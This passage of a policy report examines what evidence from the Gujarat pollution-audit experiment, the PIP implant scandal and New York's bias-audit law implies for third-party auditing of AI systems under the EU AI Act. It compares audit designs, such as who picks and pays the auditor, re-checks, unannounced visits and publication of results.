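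Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, and they argue that the parts depend on each other. With a higher fee alone, factories could still pay auditors extra for a good report, and repeat measurements alone would still leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because factories could choose whether to rehire them. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

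The stadium system's provider has the same kind of relationship with its notified body as the factories had with their auditors under the old system. A notified body may care more about its reputation than Gujarat's auditors did, and the EU's independence rules may work better. But Gujarat also had certified auditors, limits on repeat business and severe penalties, and false reports were still common. Whether the AI Act's independence rules are enough therefore needs to be checked.

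The experiment also weakens the case for having auditors check results instead of procedures. Gujarat's auditors reported results against a numerical limit, and many of their numbers were false. An auditor who wants to keep a client can misreport the stadium software's false match rate as easily as ignore a missing review.

A false match rate is also harder to check than air pollution from a chimney, which two engineers can measure with the same equipment. Two testers of the stadium software may reasonably choose different volunteers and lighting, so a re-check would need to use the provider's documented test conditions. Otherwise, the auditor could blame any difference on the new test.

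### A fraudulent product with an audited quality system

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with a cheap, home-made gel that did not meet the requirements. EU medical device law required a notified body to assess PIP's quality system, and PIP appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, the scandal broke after a check by the French medicines regulator in March 2010. The implants had been rupturing unusually often.

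The courts then had to decide how closely TÜV should have checked PIP. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman with PIP implants, sued TÜV, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the law. In February 2017, the EU court ruled in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that, under the directive then in force, a notified body had no general duty to carry out unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. That changed if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

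A French court ordered TÜV to pay damages, but an appeals court reversed the ruling, and about 1,700 women would have had to return their compensation. France's highest court overturned the reversal in October 2018 and sent the case for retrial, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018).

In February 2021, the court of appeal in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable to more than 13,000 women. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges ruled this way mainly because they found that TÜV should have noticed an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. In a later ruling, the same court awarded 13 victims between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*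 (2023).

TÜV said a similar ruling by a court in Paris contradicted both the EU judgment and a January 2021 decision by a court in Versailles. But France's highest court has confirmed that TÜV failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The French and EU rulings can be reconciled because a notified body did not have to search for fraud everywhere, but it could not ignore an obvious discrepancy.

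The PIP scandal proves that a manufacturer can pass audits of its quality system while selling a product that its procedures were supposed to rule out. It cannot show how often audits fail, because nobody hears about the frauds that audits prevent. Improving PIP's written procedures would not have protected patients, because the company did not follow them. To detect the fraud, someone had to open an implant or compare the company's purchases with its production.

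EU law on medical devices has become stricter since the Schmitt case, but the AI Act requires neither unannounced audits nor product tests during surveillance. A court could therefore apply the reasoning in Schmitt to the AI Act, though this is uncertain because Schmitt concerned a different law. If it did, the notified body might have no general duty to retest the stadium software, but it would have to act if, for example, complaints contradicted the provider's error rate.

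A software company could deceive its auditor in much the same way, by submitting one version for testing and selling another. Auditors can detect this more easily than a change of gel. They can compute a short code, called a hash, from the files of the certified version and compare it with the hash of the software in a stadium. If the files differ by even one character, the hashes will not match. The provider would then have to show that the difference came from an update that its certificate allowed.

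Auditors of AI systems can make a comparison similar to the one between gel and implants. Suppose the provider's technical documentation describes training on two million licensed photographs, but its invoices cover only 200,000. An auditor can spot this discrepancy without understanding face recognition. The provider may have a good explanation, such as photographs it took itself, but it should have to give one.

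### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent for auditing the CV tool. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The auditor measures results and does not review the developer's procedures. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible discriminatory effect. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

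**Few employers published anything at first.** About five months after the law took effect, 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others could decide that the law did not cover theirs, for example because recruiters gave its score less weight than another criterion. This meant that two employers in the same city could use the same tool and only one would need an audit.

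The paper's title refers to the fact that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or never had to follow it.

The AI Act handles this better because its provider duties do not depend on how much weight an employer gives the CV tool's score. Authorities can also find exempted systems in the EU database if their providers have registered them.

**The published audits had serious gaps.** Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours on the search because the city kept no public collection. Their 116 audits came from 44 reports, and they found the following:

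- 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8.
- 83% lacked information on the race or sex of some applicants.
- 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. Some of these used scores from a random number generator.
- Employers could rely on pooled data from other companies, so an audit might include few or none of their own applicants.
- Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year.

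Missing information can greatly change the impact ratio. Suppose the CV tool selects 200 of 400 men and 90 of 200 women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.9. The tool also ranked 100 people who did not give their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 90 in 300, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 100 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be about 1.27.

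Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits. In the extreme case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. An audit that omits many applicants cannot rule out discrimination, although neither figure shows that the tools discriminated.

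One auditor passed tools even when details were missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool, but employers may not have published audits with bad results.

**The city's own checks found little.** In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The responsible city agency examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the agency.

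Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the potential violations concerned such matters as audit quality, data, methods and the auditors' independence. The hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. (Timko and Schmidt write for a firm that conducts these bias audits.)

The agency saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the review found.

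The agency has since become more active generally. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on subjects including algorithmic decision-making. These changes may improve enforcement of the bias-audit law, but the earlier figures predate any such effect.

It is still unclear whether New York's law has reduced discrimination, but the experience shows that testing for results also requires good procedures. Someone has to collect applicants' details, choose suitable data, identify the version of the tool and act on a bad ratio. The law left much of this open. The AI Act covers more of it through its rules on data, risk management and monitoring.

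New York's law is stronger than the AI Act in one respect. It required employers to publish their audits, so researchers could discover the random scores and the missing applicants. The AI Act does not require the CV tool's provider to publish its test reports. If the provider made the same mistakes, only an authority that asked for the technical documentation would probably notice.

The Comptroller's review is also a warning for market surveillance authorities, because the right to see a test report is of little use if nobody on the staff can recognise a bad one. The city agency could have consulted the city's technology office when deciding on potential violations, but it did not.

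### Which audit designs the evidence favours

The Gujarat experiment provides the strongest evidence because it compared randomly chosen groups. PIP is a single case, and the studies from New York describe what happened without a comparison group. With those limits, the evidence supports several features that the AI Act mostly leaves out:

| Feature | Support for it | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
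| An outsider picks the auditor and pays a fixed fee | Part of the successful package in Gujarat | The provider normally chooses and always pays |
| Someone re-checks the auditor's findings | Part of the same package, and the Comptroller's review in New York | Authorities can do this, but no rule requires them to re-check a fixed share |
| The auditor arrives unannounced | Indirect support from PIP and Gujarat | No rule |
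| The auditor tests the product | PIP | Compulsory only if the provider's own tests do not satisfy the notified body |
| The results are public | Research on New York's audits | No duty to publish test reports |

Changing who chooses the auditor would have the largest effect on incentives, but it would also be the hardest change to make. Compulsory random assignment would require an amendment to the Act. If only a few notified bodies understand face recognition, a random choice among all notified bodies might select one that has only tested other products, such as lifts. Choosing at random among three competent bodies would avoid this problem and still remove most of the provider's influence.

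The size of the fee also matters. If a central fund paid auditors too little, they would have a reason to skip tests, as they seem to have done in Gujarat when factories paid them less than it cost to do a proper audit.

When the AI Office supervises a system, the Commission appears to choose the notified body, so the law already provides part of this arrangement. The Commission could add re-checks and compare the results with those of auditors that providers choose.

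Re-checks need no change in the law, because market surveillance authorities can already examine certified systems. The share they would have to check depends on how many systems each notified body approves. In Gujarat, each reading had a 20% chance of being measured again, so if an auditor falsified ten readings, the chance that an engineer would repeat at least one of them was about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

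A notified body for biometric systems may issue only a few certificates a year. If two of them were unjustified and authorities re-checked 20% of all certificates, they would have only a 36% chance of examining at least one of the two. Re-checking 50% would raise that chance to 75%. Authorities would therefore have to re-check a large share of biometric systems to put similar pressure on auditors.

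A full re-check of the stadium system would be expensive, since it might mean filming 3,000 volunteers again. An authority could first check a sample of real alerts, chosen without telling the provider, to see how many of the people flagged were on the ban list. It would need to repeat the full test only if the share of false alerts was much higher than the provider had reported.

The Gujarat experiment provides little evidence for unannounced visits because it did not compare announced audits with unannounced ones. Factories knew the dates of their audits under both systems, so they could have run their filters properly for one day. The repeat measurements were unannounced. The PIP case suggests that surprise visits could help against a company that hides things, but an auditor who reads only the quality manual during such a visit will not find the wrong gel.

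Making companies pay for the harm they cause can also influence outcomes, without relying on auditors. In Burnat and Davidson's model, such liability leads suppliers to prevent more harm even when audits and monitoring detect little. Liability could work for the stadium system, but less well for the CV tool, because rejected applicants may never learn that the tool marked them down.
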